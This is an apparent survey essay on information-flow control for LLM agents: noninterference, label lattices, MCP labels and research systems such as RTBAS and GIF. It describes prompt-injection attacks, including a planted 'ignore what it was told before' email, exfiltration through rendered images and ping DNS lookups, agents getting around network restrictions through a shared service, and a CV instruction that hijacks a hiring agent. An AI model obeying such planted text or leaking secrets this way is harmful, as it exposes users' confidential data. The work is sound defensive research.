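# Noninterference and declassification when a language model reads secret and untrusted data together

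## What noninterference requires and why a useful assistant breaks it

A computer system satisfies noninterference if changing its secret inputs changes nothing that a given observer can see. An observer is any party that can see an output or side effect of the system, including the recipients of its messages and the servers that receive its requests. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) stated the property for machines that many people use at once, and later work on programs has mostly used it as the definition of keeping a secret.

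Controlling which programs can read a file does little to control where its contents go afterward. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of a tax program on a home computer that needs the owner's finances to fill in the return and also sends billing data to the vendor. Access control can stop the program from reading the finances, but if it allows the read, it can't keep them out of the billing data.

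An assistant built on a language model has the same problem as the tax program, but its task is less precisely defined. People give it a mailbox and some documents and ask it to write to third parties based on what it finds. If its reply to a colleague depends on a private document, noninterference fails, yet the user often wants that dependence. Whoever deploys such an assistant therefore needs to allow exceptions. A deliberate exception is usually called declassification, or release, and it lets information derived from secret data reach an observer who isn't allowed to read that data. A release rule specifies which declassifications the assistant may make. Whether a principled release rule exists is an open question. Controlling flows may simply move the judgment about what to release to whoever approves the release.

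### The 1982 definition

Goguen and Meseguer treat a system as a state machine with users, states, commands and outputs. One function gives the next state when a user issues a command, and another gives what each user sees in each state. A history is a sequence *w* of user-and-command pairs, applied in order from a fixed initial state. The notation see(*u*, *w*) means what user *u* sees after *w*.

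Take a group *G* of users whose activity should stay hidden, and a group *G′* who should learn nothing of it. Let purge(*w*) be what remains of *w* after deleting every command that a member of *G* issued. Then *G* does not interfere with *G′* when

```
see(u, w) = see(u, purge(w))
```

for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G′*. The members of *G* might as well have stayed at home.

The condition is strict enough to hide even whether a file has been created. Goguen and Meseguer also state it for a set of commands instead of a group of users, and take as an example the commands that create, write, modify or delete a particular file. If those commands do not interfere with *u*, and the file did not exist at the start, then *u* will always be told that the file does not exist, whatever anyone has done to it since. Even an "access denied" message would break the condition if it appeared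 only when the file existed.

In their scheme, a security policy is a set of such assertions. The military arrangement of unclassified, secret and top-secret users becomes one assertion for each pair of levels: users at or above the higher level do not interfere with users at or below the lower one. Their scheme leaves out some problems by design, including the case where someone works out a secret by combining facts they are allowed to read.

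Most later work uses an equivalent form that compares two runs. Take any two histories *w* and *w′* that differ only in the commands of *G*, so that purge(*w*) = purge(*w′*). The two-run form requires that see(*u*, *w*) = see(*u*, *w′*). *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013) gives both versions, and *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) has a proposition that includes their equivalence. The argument is short. If the deletion form holds, then

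```
see(u, w) = see(u, purge(w)) = see(u, purge(w′)) = see(u, w′)
```

which is the two-run form. In the other direction, purging an already purged sequence deletes nothing more, so *w* and purge(*w*) are themselves two histories that differ only in *G*'s commands, and the two-run form makes them look the same to *u*.

For a mailbox assistant, the secret is usually a stored document rather than a command. Deleting commands does not affect documents that were in the machine from the start, because both histories begin in the same state. Researchers who analyse programs therefore vary the initial data. As Smith defines it, a program satisfies noninterference if running it on any two memories that agree on the public variables produces memories that also agree on them, provided that both runs finish. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) describes the usual proof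 method in the same terms, as showing that an attacker can observe no difference between two executions that differ only in their confidential input. For an assistant, this means that an outsider cannot distinguish two runs that have the same request and the same other mail but different secrets.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, separated two ways in which a secret can reach an output. In an explicit flow, the program copies secret data into the output:

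```
leak = 0
leak = secret
print(leak)
```

With a secret of 6 the program prints 6, and with a secret of 7 it prints 7. The two runs differ only in the secret and they look different, so noninterference fails. In an implicit flow, the secret affects which action the program takes, and the action reveals the secret:

```
leak = 1
if secret is even: leak = 0
print(leak)
```

No line of the program copies the secret, but the program prints 0 for a secret of 6 and 1 for a secret of 7, which reveals the last bit. When the secret is 7, the assignment `leak = 0` never runs. A monitor that checks each assignment as it happens therefore finds nothing wrong, because the program has only stored a constant in `leak` and printed it. Denning pointed out that the information flows whether or not the conditional statement executes. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude more generally that confidentiality is a property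 of the set of all possible runs and cannot be determined from a single run.

Agents produce implicit flows easily. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give the example of an agent that manages a bank account. It receives a planted instruction to email a word to an outside address if the balance exceeds a threshold. The word is the same for every customer, but anyone who receives the email learns that the balance is above the threshold.

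How much leaks also depends on what the observer can see. Smith shows a program that loops forever unless the secret is zero, so anyone who can see whether it stops can learn whether the secret is zero. Another of his examples, adapted from Johan Agat, has two branches that in theory do the same amount of work, but on a real server it took twice as long when the secret was zero because of how it used the data cache. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that a system protects confidential information only with respect to a model of what attackers and users can observe.

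Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) choose such a model for assistants in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Their adversary cannot see the language model's inputs or outputs, but can see the effects of some tool calls (functions that the surrounding software runs at the model's request). For example, a search of the public web may be visible from outside because the visit can show up in a site's analytics, while reading a corporate database may not be.

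### Labels, the lattice and the join

Nobody can compare every pair of runs of a working system, so designers attach a label to each piece of data and check the labels instead. A confidentiality label marks who may read the data. Denning's model uses a set of security classes, a relation that defines which class may flow into which, and an operator that assigns a class to anything computed from several inputs. Under mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound, called their join. The join is the least restrictive label that respects the labels of all the inputs.

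Her reasons for the join are practical. A result must be at least as restricted as each of its inputs, because if a system allowed `c = a + b` but forbade `c = a`, a program could get around the ban by setting `b` to zero and running the permitted line. The result should also be no more restricted than the inputs together require, because if both may flow to some destination separately, anything computed from them may go there too. In one of her examples, the labels are sets of categories such as medical, financial and criminal. A record that combines medical and financial information takes both categories and may flow only to places marked for both.

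Costa and colleagues use sets of readers, which suit office work better. Each document's label lists the people who may read it, so a shorter list is more restrictive. The join of two labels is the intersection of their lists. If Ann and Bob may read one memo, and Bob and Carol another, then only Bob may read a summary of the two.

Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba with observing that integrity is the dual of confidentiality, which keeps information from reaching inappropriate destinations. An integrity label marks who may have influenced data, so that information from inappropriate sources can be kept out of places that need better ones. Smith's version has two levels, with untainted below tainted, so untainted data may flow into a tainted variable but tainted data may not flow into an untainted one. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that persist across queries, applies the same rule to actions,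 so that low-integrity data should not influence an action that requires inputs of higher integrity.

For an assistant, low-integrity data is untrusted data, meaning that someone other than the user or operator could have written it, so it may contain instructions. Garby and colleagues combine integrity and secrecy labels in the smallest useful lattice. A value can be marked U for untrusted, S for secret, both, or neither. A summary of a secret memo and a web page gets both marks.

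Integrity differs from confidentiality in one respect, which Sabelfeld and Myers point out. A system can damage integrity without any outside influence, simply by computing something wrong. Costa and colleagues similarly note that a language model can misread the user's intentions even when all the data is trusted. An integrity label records only where data came from, so a summary made entirely from trusted sources can still be false.

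### The downgrading problem

A login screen violates noninterference. If a user types "swordfish" in two runs, and the stored password is "swordfish" in the first and "marlin" in the second, the screen accepts the guess in the first run and refuses it in the second. The runs differ only in the secret, but the user sees different results. To satisfy noninterference, the screen would have to respond to each guess the same way whatever the stored password was, so it couldn't check passwords.

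Publishing an average violates noninterference for the same reason. Suppose three employees earn 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and the company publishes the average, 50. If the last salary were 90, the published figure would be 60. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, use both examples to show that noninterference rejects programs most people would call secure. Smith adds the census, which must keep individual returns private but publish the totals to serve its purpose. He also mentions encryption. The ciphertext depends on the plaintext, so sending it over an open line violates noninterference even when nobody can decrypt it.

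This is the downgrading problem. Useful systems have to move some information from a more secret class to a less secret one, and noninterference doesn't distinguish proper moves from improper ones. A refused guess at the login screen rules out only one password, and the average salary stays the same if two employees swap salaries. Smith doubts that a tolerance for such small leaks will hold up, because a malicious program can exploit it repeatedly to leak a great deal.

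Goguen and Meseguer allowed for exceptions. Their conditional assertions require noninterference only while some condition on the history holds. One of their examples is a command that permanently drops the user who issues it to the lowest security level. The common alternative was a "trusted process", a subsystem with permission to violate the policy. They thought it unnecessarily dangerous to let such a subsystem take arbitrary actions, and wanted designers to state exactly how it may interact with the rest of the system and then verify that it does only that. An assistant free to decide what to mention in an email is a trusted process in this sense, and requiring a release rule for it makes the same demand. Researchers have since developed formal ways to state such rules, according to what a system may release, on whose authority, where and when.

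### Why a language model is a hard case

In an ordinary program, an analyst can identify the lines that never use the secret. Under Smith's rules, an expression is secret if it contains a secret variable and public otherwise, so a payroll program may read the salaries on one line and print today's date on the next. The analyst needs to check only the outputs that mention a secret or sit inside a branch that tests one.

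A language model has no such lines. Before each response, as Costa and colleagues describe it, the software around the model turns the whole conversation into a single string: the developer's instructions, the user's request, and every email or document that a tool has fetched. The model computes a probability distribution over the next token, a word or piece of a word. The software draws a token from the distribution, appends it, and repeats:

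```
next token  ~  P( · | everything in the context, all tokens so far )
```

Garby and colleagues build their formal model of agents on this fact. In their model, each response is a sample from a distribution that depends on all earlier prompts and responses together. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, also observes that even if a developer explains which part of the string to obey and which part only to read, the computation of the next token still depends on both. Under Smith's rule, this computation is a single expression containing every input, so if one salary is in the context, every token counts as secret.

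That does not mean every token leaks. An assistant that has just read a salary list will very likely give the same date for a public holiday whatever the salaries are. But any such independence is an accident of training, specific to that prompt, and inspecting the program cannot establish it. Testing two different salary lists helps a little but leaves all the others untested. Because the software samples its tokens, the test should also compare distributions of answers rather than single answers, which is why Garby and colleagues prove a probabilistic form of noninterference for programs that call models. Telling the model to keep the salaries secret may make a leak much less likely, but it does not restore independence, because the instruction only adds to the context and the output is still conditioned on the salaries.

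Designers mostly respond by assuming that a result depends on every input and labelling it with the join, or least upper bound, of the inputs' labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for developers who build agents, recommends this for any derived result. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, also joins labels conservatively, but states that the system does not establish noninterference or work out by itself when a result is independent of an input. The holiday date in the example would therefore keep the label of the salary list. When labels can only rise, results end up with labels too sensitive for their intended use, a problem Sabelfeld and Myers call "label creep".

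Letting the model decide when to make exceptions would be the obvious way to relax noninterference, but it raises a problem that Smith describes for ordinary programs. He considers explicit declassification statements reasonable when the programmer is neither malicious nor incompetent, but not in downloaded code of unknown origin, because if such code may declassify at will, it becomes unclear what security property remains. A model's own decisions resemble the downloaded code more than the honest programmer's. Microsoft offers a similar rule of thumb: whatever an agent can do in response to a user's request, it can also do because the model makes a mistake or because an attacker has planted instructions in something it read.

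### Answering the reader and releasing to others

The same model output can require declassification for one reader and not for another. Suppose a personnel manager asks for a summary of salary files that she may read, and the assistant shows it on her screen. Every sentence depends on secrets, but nothing has been declassified because the only observer may read all the sources. If the assistant sends the same summary to a colleague who may not read the files, that is a release, even if the wording is identical.

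Text labeled with a set of permitted readers *R* may go to a set of recipients *T* without declassification if everyone in *T* is also in *R*. Otherwise, sending it is a release to each recipient who isn't in *R*. A Microsoft sample policy for posting to a chat channel applies this test by subtracting the permitted readers from the channel's members and listing whoever is left in a prompt to the user.

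Messages are the most visible kind of release, but an assistant can also release secrets through web searches and links. When it searches the public web, the search company receives the query, including any confidential figure the model has put in it. Leaks through links are easier to miss. If the summary on the manager's screen includes an image whose address points to somebody else's server and contains a salary, her software sends the salary to that server when it fetches the image, even though she has sent nothing herself. Microsoft therefore suggests treating rendered links as public channels unless they lead to hosts on an explicit list. Showing an answer to someone who is allowed to read the data avoids the need for declassification only if displaying it causes no traffic to anyone else.

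Confusing the two situations makes safeguards too strict or too loose. A ban on stating salaries makes the assistant useless to the manager, who is entitled to the numbers, while a check on outgoing mail alone lets the image through. Integrity is a separate problem in both situations, because text planted in one of the files can distort even a summary that never leaves the manager's screen.

### Alex's inbox

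An example from Microsoft combines most of these difficulties. Alex asks an assistant with access to the mailbox to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who has also written, is curious about the quarter but isn't allowed to learn the figures before they are published. Suppose he has asked about them directly. Suppose also, going beyond Microsoft's example, that a stranger has emailed Alex instructions for the assistant, like those in an example from Costa and colleagues, to ignore what it was told before and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

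| Message | What it holds | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| From Priya | Unpublished quarterly sales figures | Alex, Priya |
| From Marco | A question about the quarter | Alex, Marco |
| From the stranger | Instructions meant for the assistant | Alex, the stranger |

Alex wrote none of the three emails, so strictly speaking, all of them are untrusted data, although only the stranger's contains instructions. An operator might reasonably decide to trust mail from colleagues.

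Once the assistant has read Priya's message and Marco's, anything it writes carries the join of the two labels. Microsoft computes the permitted readers as {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The assistant may show Alex a summary of the whole inbox, but it may not answer Marco on its own, because he is not in the set. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could have replied to him. The stranger's email doesn't change the set of readers, which already contains only Alex. The check that stops the reply to Marco would also stop the assistant from forwarding Priya's figures to the stranger.

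The two-run test compares the assistant's replies to Marco when the inbox stays fixed and Priya's figures are swapped for worse ones. A reply that says sales rose by eight per cent will change, so Marco learns something he should not. A reply that he will have to wait for the announcement may be word for word the same in both runs, in which case it tells him nothing about the figures. The label {Alex} blocks both replies, even if the second passes the test. A reply can also leak without containing a number, if the assistant writes to Marco cheerfully after a good quarter and puts him off after a bad one.

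The assistant cannot answer Priya without a release either. If Alex wants to thank her for the preview, the assistant cannot send the note, because it has since read Marco's question and she is not one of that question's readers. It could not even quote her own figures back to her. If the labels are taken literally, it can answer only Alex.

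## Labelling what the model reads and what it writes

To write a release rule for Alex's assistant, the operator lists the observers, labels everything the assistant can read, and works out from those labels who may see each thing it writes. Under strict labels the assistant can answer only Alex, so the operator will also want to know when an output can safely carry a less restrictive label than the join of its input labels.

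### Who can see an output

The people an assistant writes to are the easiest observers to list. Every member of a chat channel can read a message posted there, and everyone who can open a shared document can read a note in it. Designers more often miss the machines that receive data as a side effect of another action.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from several companies and universities, analyses eleven real attacks on agents. Two of them leaked data to a server without an explicit write to it. In the first, text planted in a document or website got into the memory feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by rendering an invisible image with the user's data in its address. In the second, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant,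 to read secrets such as API keys and pass them to the `ping` command. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown domains, but mistakenly let `ping` run without it. A computer has to look up a host's name before pinging it, and this lookup sent the keys to the attacker.

Services that fetch data for an agent also belong on the list. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they used a shared service for downloading software packages to get around restrictions on direct connections. The service could make outgoing requests for them, and it stored data that agents in other, supposedly isolated runs could read.

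Observers can also see what an assistant stores, but later. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent with one tool that may send private messages and another that reads sent messages and labels them public. The agent could turn a secret into public data by sending it to the user and reading it back. A log has the same weakness if it records the arguments of every tool call and more people can open it than could open the sources. So does a cache that reuses old answers for similar questions. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) suggests storing a label with each cached answer.

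For Alex's assistant, the list might begin like this:

| Action | Who may learn something |
|---|---|
| Replying to Marco | Marco, and anyone else on the thread |
| Searching the web | The search company, and the sites whose pages the assistant opens |
| Showing Alex a summary with a remote image | Alex, and the server that holds the image |
| Running a command that contacts a host | The host, and the name servers that handle the lookup |
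| Writing to a log, cache or memory | Everyone who can read it later, including other sessions |

Marco can also see whether he gets a reply at all. This matters for some of the cleverer ways of choosing a label, even though the assistant sends no data when it stays silent.

### Who assigns the labels

Many organisations already have usable labels. Siddiqui and colleagues mention mail servers that mark external messages, and office software that records a document's sensitivity and the roles that may open it. For an email, the sender and recipients are a natural reader set. Developers can also label a tool's inputs and outputs once, when they write the tool's description.

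Some data will have no label. Siddiqui and colleagues give an unlabelled document the most restrictive label, while Zhong and colleagues treat an unlabelled region of text as public and trusted. If somebody forgets to label a salary file, the permissive default lets the assistant send it to anyone, and the restrictive default stops the assistant from sending it at all. An operator who cares about secrets needs the restrictive default, even though it will cause many needless refusals at first.

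Both groups assume that the labels are correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore counts labels as part of the trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure breaks the security of the whole system. Suppose the software that connects Alex's assistant to the mail server misreads a distribution list and adds Marco to the readers of Priya's preview. The intersection is now {Alex, Marco}, the check passes, and Marco gets the sales figures. The policy engine has worked correctly, so it raises no alarm, and the error carries over to every summary that draws on the preview. A label that is too restrictive does less damage. It blocks harmless messages or makes the assistant ask Alex for approval, although Zhong and colleagues warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking.

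A label can also become outdated. When the company publishes its results in a press release, the sales figures stop being secret, but Priya's email is still labelled {Alex, Priya}. The label is attached to the message, so publishing the same figures elsewhere doesn't change it.

### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

An agent usually gets its data from several vendors' tools, so the labels have to travel with the data. Many agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests and results. Microsoft and GitHub put the labels in the protocol's existing metadata field, so older software can ignore them.

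A label can cover a whole message or just one part of it, which is useful because a single tool result often mixes data from several sources. In Microsoft's example of a request to post in a chat channel, the request as a whole is labelled untrusted and public, while the text of the post is labelled trusted and restricted to two readers. A part without its own label inherits the label of the part that encloses it. Inside the model's context, which is a single stream of tokens, it is less obvious where to put the boundaries between labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using existing boundaries, such as those between messages, or labelling web text by the site it came from.

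GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results if the client asks for them. It labels files and issues from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories "private" and "trusted". Microsoft shows how this stops a known attack in which a stranger opens an issue in a public repository and asks for information from a private one. Once the agent has read both the issue and the private data, its context is untrusted and private, and a policy can forbid it from posting publicly.

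The scheme takes little work to implement because the server already records which repositories are private, but it is crude. An employee might paste a customer's bug report into a private repository, and the scheme would treat any instructions in that report as trusted. It also gives two private repositories the same "private" label even if they have different members, so the label alone gives no reason to stop an agent from copying text from one to the other. Reader sets would catch the copying, but somebody would have to supply and maintain them.

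On the client side, GitHub's command-line assistant has experimental support for labels. It keeps one label for the whole context, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to the next call. It enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own server. For servers that send no labels, Microsoft has released a gateway that adds them. Someone still has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that computes their labels and choose a policy. Microsoft describes all of this as prototypes and plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal to add labels and policies to the protocol.

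Microsoft also suggests a method that takes less work, based on the hints that MCP tools can already carry. A tool that only reads, and only from a closed system, may always run. A tool that only reads but has access to the open world, such as web search, may run only when all its arguments are public. The method depends on the hints describing each tool correctly.

### How labels accumulate over a session

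Let *R* be the set of people who may read anything the assistant writes from its current context. When the assistant reads a new item whose permitted readers are *r*, the set becomes

```
R_new = R ∩ r
```

An intersection can only stay the same or shrink. Suppose Alex's request carries no restriction of its own, the company has four employees, and the assistant works through four messages in order:

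| Item read | Who may read the item | Who may read what the assistant writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Staff announcement | Alex, Priya, Marco, Dana | Alex, Priya, Marco, Dana |
| Budget thread | Alex, Priya, Dana | Alex, Priya, Dana |
| Priya's sales preview | Alex, Priya | Alex, Priya |
| Marco's question | Alex, Marco | Alex |

After reading the announcement, the assistant may write to anyone in the company. Once it reads the budget thread, it may no longer write to Marco, even though it has not yet seen any sales figures. The last row repeats the calculation from Alex's inbox, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. Summarising does not enlarge this set, because the summary goes back into the context with the label {Alex}.

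The order in which the assistant reads affects what it can do during the session. If it had opened Marco's email right after the announcement, it could have answered him before reading anything he is not allowed to see. At the end of the session, the set is {Alex} in either case.

Integrity labels accumulate in the same way. One page from the open web makes the whole context untrusted for the rest of the session. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result label explosion, an extreme form of the label creep that Sabelfeld and Myers described.

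If a system could show that the reply telling Marco to wait does not depend on the figures, it could label that reply {Alex, Marco} and send it. Several research groups have tried to find such cases automatically.

### Regenerating the answer from fewer inputs

Siddiqui and colleagues look for a smaller set of documents from which the model could have given almost the same answer. The procedure runs as follows:

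1. The model answers from the whole context.
2. The system takes a less restrictive label and removes every document that the label does not allow.
3. It measures how likely the model would have been to write the same answer from the documents that remain.
4. If the answer is still likely enough, the system accepts the label and tries to relax it further.
5. The model writes a fresh answer from the remaining documents only, and the system returns this answer with the accepted label.

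They measure likelihood by perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. The system accepts a smaller context if perplexity rises by no more than a tolerance, λ, which was 0.2 in their experiment with agents.

In an example with invented probabilities, the assistant first drafts a reply to Marco that says "you will have to wait for the announcement". The average token probability is 0.8, so the perplexity is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Without Priya's email, the probability falls to 0.75 and the perplexity rises to 1.33. The increase of 0.08 is within the tolerance, so the assistant writes the reply again from Marco's email alone and may send it. If the draft had instead been "sales rose by eight per cent", removing Priya's email might reduce the average probability to 0.4. The perplexity would then rise to 2.5, and the label would stay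 at {Alex} because the increase exceeds the tolerance.

The method also deals with the outdated label on Priya's email. Once the press release is in the context, the model can give the eight per cent figure without her email, so the answer can take the label of the press release.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 models. In a synthetic test with invented personal records, each question came with 14 documents that all had different labels, which gives about 16,000 possible combinations of labels. The system found exactly the right set of labels for 86 per cent of the questions. When the researchers asked the larger model which documents had mattered, it was right for 13 per cent. With pairs of news articles, the smaller model relaxed the label in 57 per cent of the cases where that was possible, and the larger one in 39 per cent. In conversations with a tool-using agent, the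 figures were 85 per cent for the smaller model and 95 per cent for the larger one.

The agent figures are based on 20 conversations in which a better label was possible. Both the news test and the agent test used integrity labels, so neither measures how often the method would let an assistant send a useful message without revealing a secret. In the synthetic and news tests, the researchers scored the correct answer from the dataset instead of the model's own draft. In the worst case, the number of extra model calls grows exponentially with the number of documents. Reader sets are a difficult case because almost every email in a mailbox can have a different one.

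The safety claim is stronger than the accuracy figures. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that the text the system returns depends only on documents that the text's label allows, even if the system misjudges which documents mattered or an attacker misleads it. The argument works for the text, because the model wrote the final answer without the other documents in its input and so couldn't have copied anything from them.

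However, the system chose the label by examining a draft that the model had written from all its inputs. Suppose the assistant tends to quote the figures after a good quarter and to tell Marco to wait after a bad one. After a good quarter, the draft depends on Priya's email, so the label stays at {Alex} and Marco receives no reply. After a bad quarter, the model can regenerate the draft without her email, so Marco receives a new reply telling him to wait. The wording of that reply reveals nothing about sales, but if Marco knows how the assistant works, he can infer whether the quarter was good from whether a reply arrives. This implicit flow results from the order of the steps, so it occurs even if the model regenerates every answer perfectly.

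A system can close this channel when it knows the recipient in advance. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a system that knows the label it needs can skip the search and retrieve only the documents which that label allows. If Alex asks for a reply to Marco, the assistant can leave out Priya's email before writing. Neither the text nor the decision to send it then depends on her figures, as long as nothing in her email led the assistant to write to Marco. The search is useful mainly when nobody knows yet where an answer will go, which is also when the choice of label can leak information.

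### Selecting the inputs with attention

RTBAS, the system of Zhong and colleagues, avoids the search. It divides the conversation into regions with their own labels, and a component called a screener predicts which regions matter for the next step. The system joins the labels of those regions and hides every region that the joined label does not allow. The model then chooses its tool call using only the regions that remain. If the policy for that tool doesn't permit the joined label, the system asks the user.

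Suppose the screener picks only Marco's email as relevant to the reply. The joined label is {Alex, Marco}, so the system hides Priya's email, which Marco may not read. The staff announcement stays visible even though the screener did not pick it, because Alex and Marco may both read it.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One asks a second language model which regions are relevant. The other uses attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It runs a small open model on the conversation and uses that model's attention scores to estimate how much worse the model would predict the output if a given input token were missing. A small neural network then classifies each region as relevant or irrelevant. Because the attention scores come from the small model, the method is usable for commercial models whose internals are hidden.

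The scores are noisy. In one test, Zhong and colleagues compared inputs that a tool call depended on with inputs that it did not. For agents based on GPT-4o, only 14 per cent of the scores for real dependencies fell below 0.2, but for Claude the share was 44 per cent. Most scores for irrelevant inputs were also below 0.2, so with Claude a low score often could not distinguish the two. The neural network's accuracy on test data was about 81 per cent.

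The complete system did much better than its screener. Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy and lost less than 2 per cent of task performance on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the data contains injected instructions. The hiding step explains much of the difference. If the screener misses a region that the agent needs, the system usually hides it, and the agent does its task less well. If the screener includes too much, the user gets more requests for approval. The results also depend on the integrity labels that Zhong and colleagues added to the benchmark. They wrote a separate benchmark for accidental leaks of private data. In all but one of its tasks, RTBAS allowed the same tool calls without user approval as it would have with a perfect screener.

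They conclude that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security. As with regeneration, this holds for the text of a tool call, which the model writes without seeing the hidden regions, but not for the screener's choice of regions. The screener reads the full conversation, including Priya's figures and whatever the stranger wrote, and its choice can determine whether a message goes out or waits for Alex. By the rule for branches that test a secret, that choice should carry the join of everything the screener read, which is the same label the call would have had without screening.

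### Measuring influence with GIF

Attention scores have no agreed meaning as an amount of information. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that has one, Geometric Information Flow, which estimates how much an output reveals about a small random change to part of the prompt.

A model turns each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding. Štorek and colleagues take a stretch of the prompt, such as one sentence of an email, and add a small random change *U* to its embeddings, with variance τ in every direction. The change shifts the probabilities of the next token. The mutual information between *U* and that token measures how much someone learns about *U* by seeing the token. It is zero if the token is independent of *U*.

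Computing this exactly for a large model is impractical, so they replace the model with a simpler channel that behaves almost identically for small changes. A matrix *M* describes how sensitive the output is. For a particular small change *u*, the new distribution of the next token differs from the old one by about ½ *u*ᵀ*Mu*, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. The simpler channel multiplies *U* by a matrix *A*, chosen so that *AᵀA* = *M*, and adds random noise *N*:

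```
Y   = A·U + N,      U ~ Normal(0, τI),   N ~ Normal(0, I)

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM) = ½ Σ log(1 + τλ_i)
```

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of *M*, which give its sensitivity in different directions. A direction that has no effect on the output has an eigenvalue of zero, so it contributes nothing. If τ is 0.1 and a direction has an eigenvalue of 30, that direction contributes ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit.

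Štorek and colleagues prove that this formula does not underestimate the true flow when the changes are small enough:

```
I(U; next token)  ≤  GIF + o(τ)     as τ → 0
```

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof first writes the mutual information as the average divergence between the output after a change and the average output over all changes. Replacing the average output with the original output can only increase this number, and a computer can evaluate the original output. For small changes, the larger number equals the formula, apart from the error term. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, and they state that the check covers the mathematics and not any deployed model.

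In the paper's main illustration, a company's agent screens job applicants. The company's instructions require five years of experience with Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript, some Python, and a CV containing an instruction to recommend the candidate anyway at a salary of $200,000. The agent follows that instruction. GIF attributes 82 bits of the flow into the recommendation to the planted instruction, 27 to the company's instructions and 16 to the rest of the text. These figures measure how the recommendation responds to small changes in the embeddings, not how many bits of the CV a reader could recover from it, and they depend on the chosen τ.

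Even this formula takes too long to compute for a long conversation, so the working system estimates the sum of the eigenvalues from a few random probes. On 150 tokens from AgentDojo, the version that used the least computation ranked the inputs almost as the exact calculation did, with a correlation of 0.96. The scores were less accurate, and even the version that used the most computation in the tests had a relative error of about 36 per cent. The ranking of the inputs is therefore more reliable than the estimated number of bits.

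#### Results without and with a judge

Štorek and colleagues ran agents based on six open models on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB test prompt injection, and AgentDAM tests whether agents leak private data while they use websites. In the first experiment, GIF ranked the input tokens by their influence on each action, and the researchers measured what share of the top *k* belonged to an injected instruction or to private data. They checked whether this share was higher in runs where the agent had broken the policy. No language model judged the results of this experiment.

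They report the result as AUROC, the probability that a run with a violation scores higher than a run without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the averages over all six models as *k* rises from 5 to 50, with their own reimplementation of the attention method from RTBAS for comparison:

| Benchmark | GIF | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (injection) | 0.75 to 0.91 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| MSB (injection) | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.53 to 0.76 |
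| AgentDAM (privacy) | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.57 |

GIF's average score beats attention's on every benchmark, but GIF does worst on privacy, the benchmark closest to Alex's problem. Its AUROC there is 0.75, so a harmless run would outscore a harmful one about a quarter of the time. Štorek and colleagues claim that GIF has near-perfect recall (it misses almost no violations) without a judge, but their tables for this experiment contain no recall figures. The experiment also assumes that somebody has already marked exactly which tokens are private or injected.

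In the second experiment, GIF selected the one to three most influential stretches of text, and a language model acting as judge read them and allowed or refused the action. Detection was between 0.97 and 1.22 times as good as when the same model read the whole run, depending on the model and the measure. On the two injection benchmarks, showing only the single most influential stretch cut the number of tokens by 63 to 73 per cent. A small model, Qwen 3 8B, gained the most and matched GPT-5.5 on those benchmarks at less than an eightieth of the cost. On AgentDAM the reduction in tokens was only about a fifth, because there was less irrelevant text for the judge to skip.

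So GIF can help a judge find the passages worth reading, but the judge still has to decide whether the influence was wrong. Štorek and colleagues leave a formal rule for that decision to future work.

#### What a small score leaves open

Noninterference covers every possible change of the secret, while GIF's guarantee covers small changes around its present value. Suppose the assistant writes cheerfully to Marco with probability 1/(1 + e^−s), where *s* is the percentage change in sales. At *s* = 8 the probability is 0.9997 and a small change in sales hardly affects it, so with τ = 1 the GIF formula gives about 0.0002 bits. But if sales had fallen by 8 per cent, the probability would have been 0.0003. Marco can therefore tell the rise from the fall almost perfectly by the tone of the email, and if both were equally likely beforehand, he learns almost one bit.

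The problem is worse with real text, because replacing "rose" with "fell" moves an embedding much further than a small perturbation does. A low score can therefore help an operator decide which messages to check first, but it cannot justify removing Priya's label. Likewise, in one example GIF gives zero flow to a home address that an agent left out of a public post. This is evidence that small changes to the address have no effect on the post, but it does not establish that the agent would have left out any other address.

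The proof applies to the model that GIF analyses. To reduce computation, Štorek and colleagues also tried analysing a model with 0.6 billion parameters instead of the one that ran the agent. Detection barely changed, even when the agent's model was 200 times larger and from a different family. That is useful evidence for ranking, but the bound then applies to the smaller model rather than the one that wrote the message.

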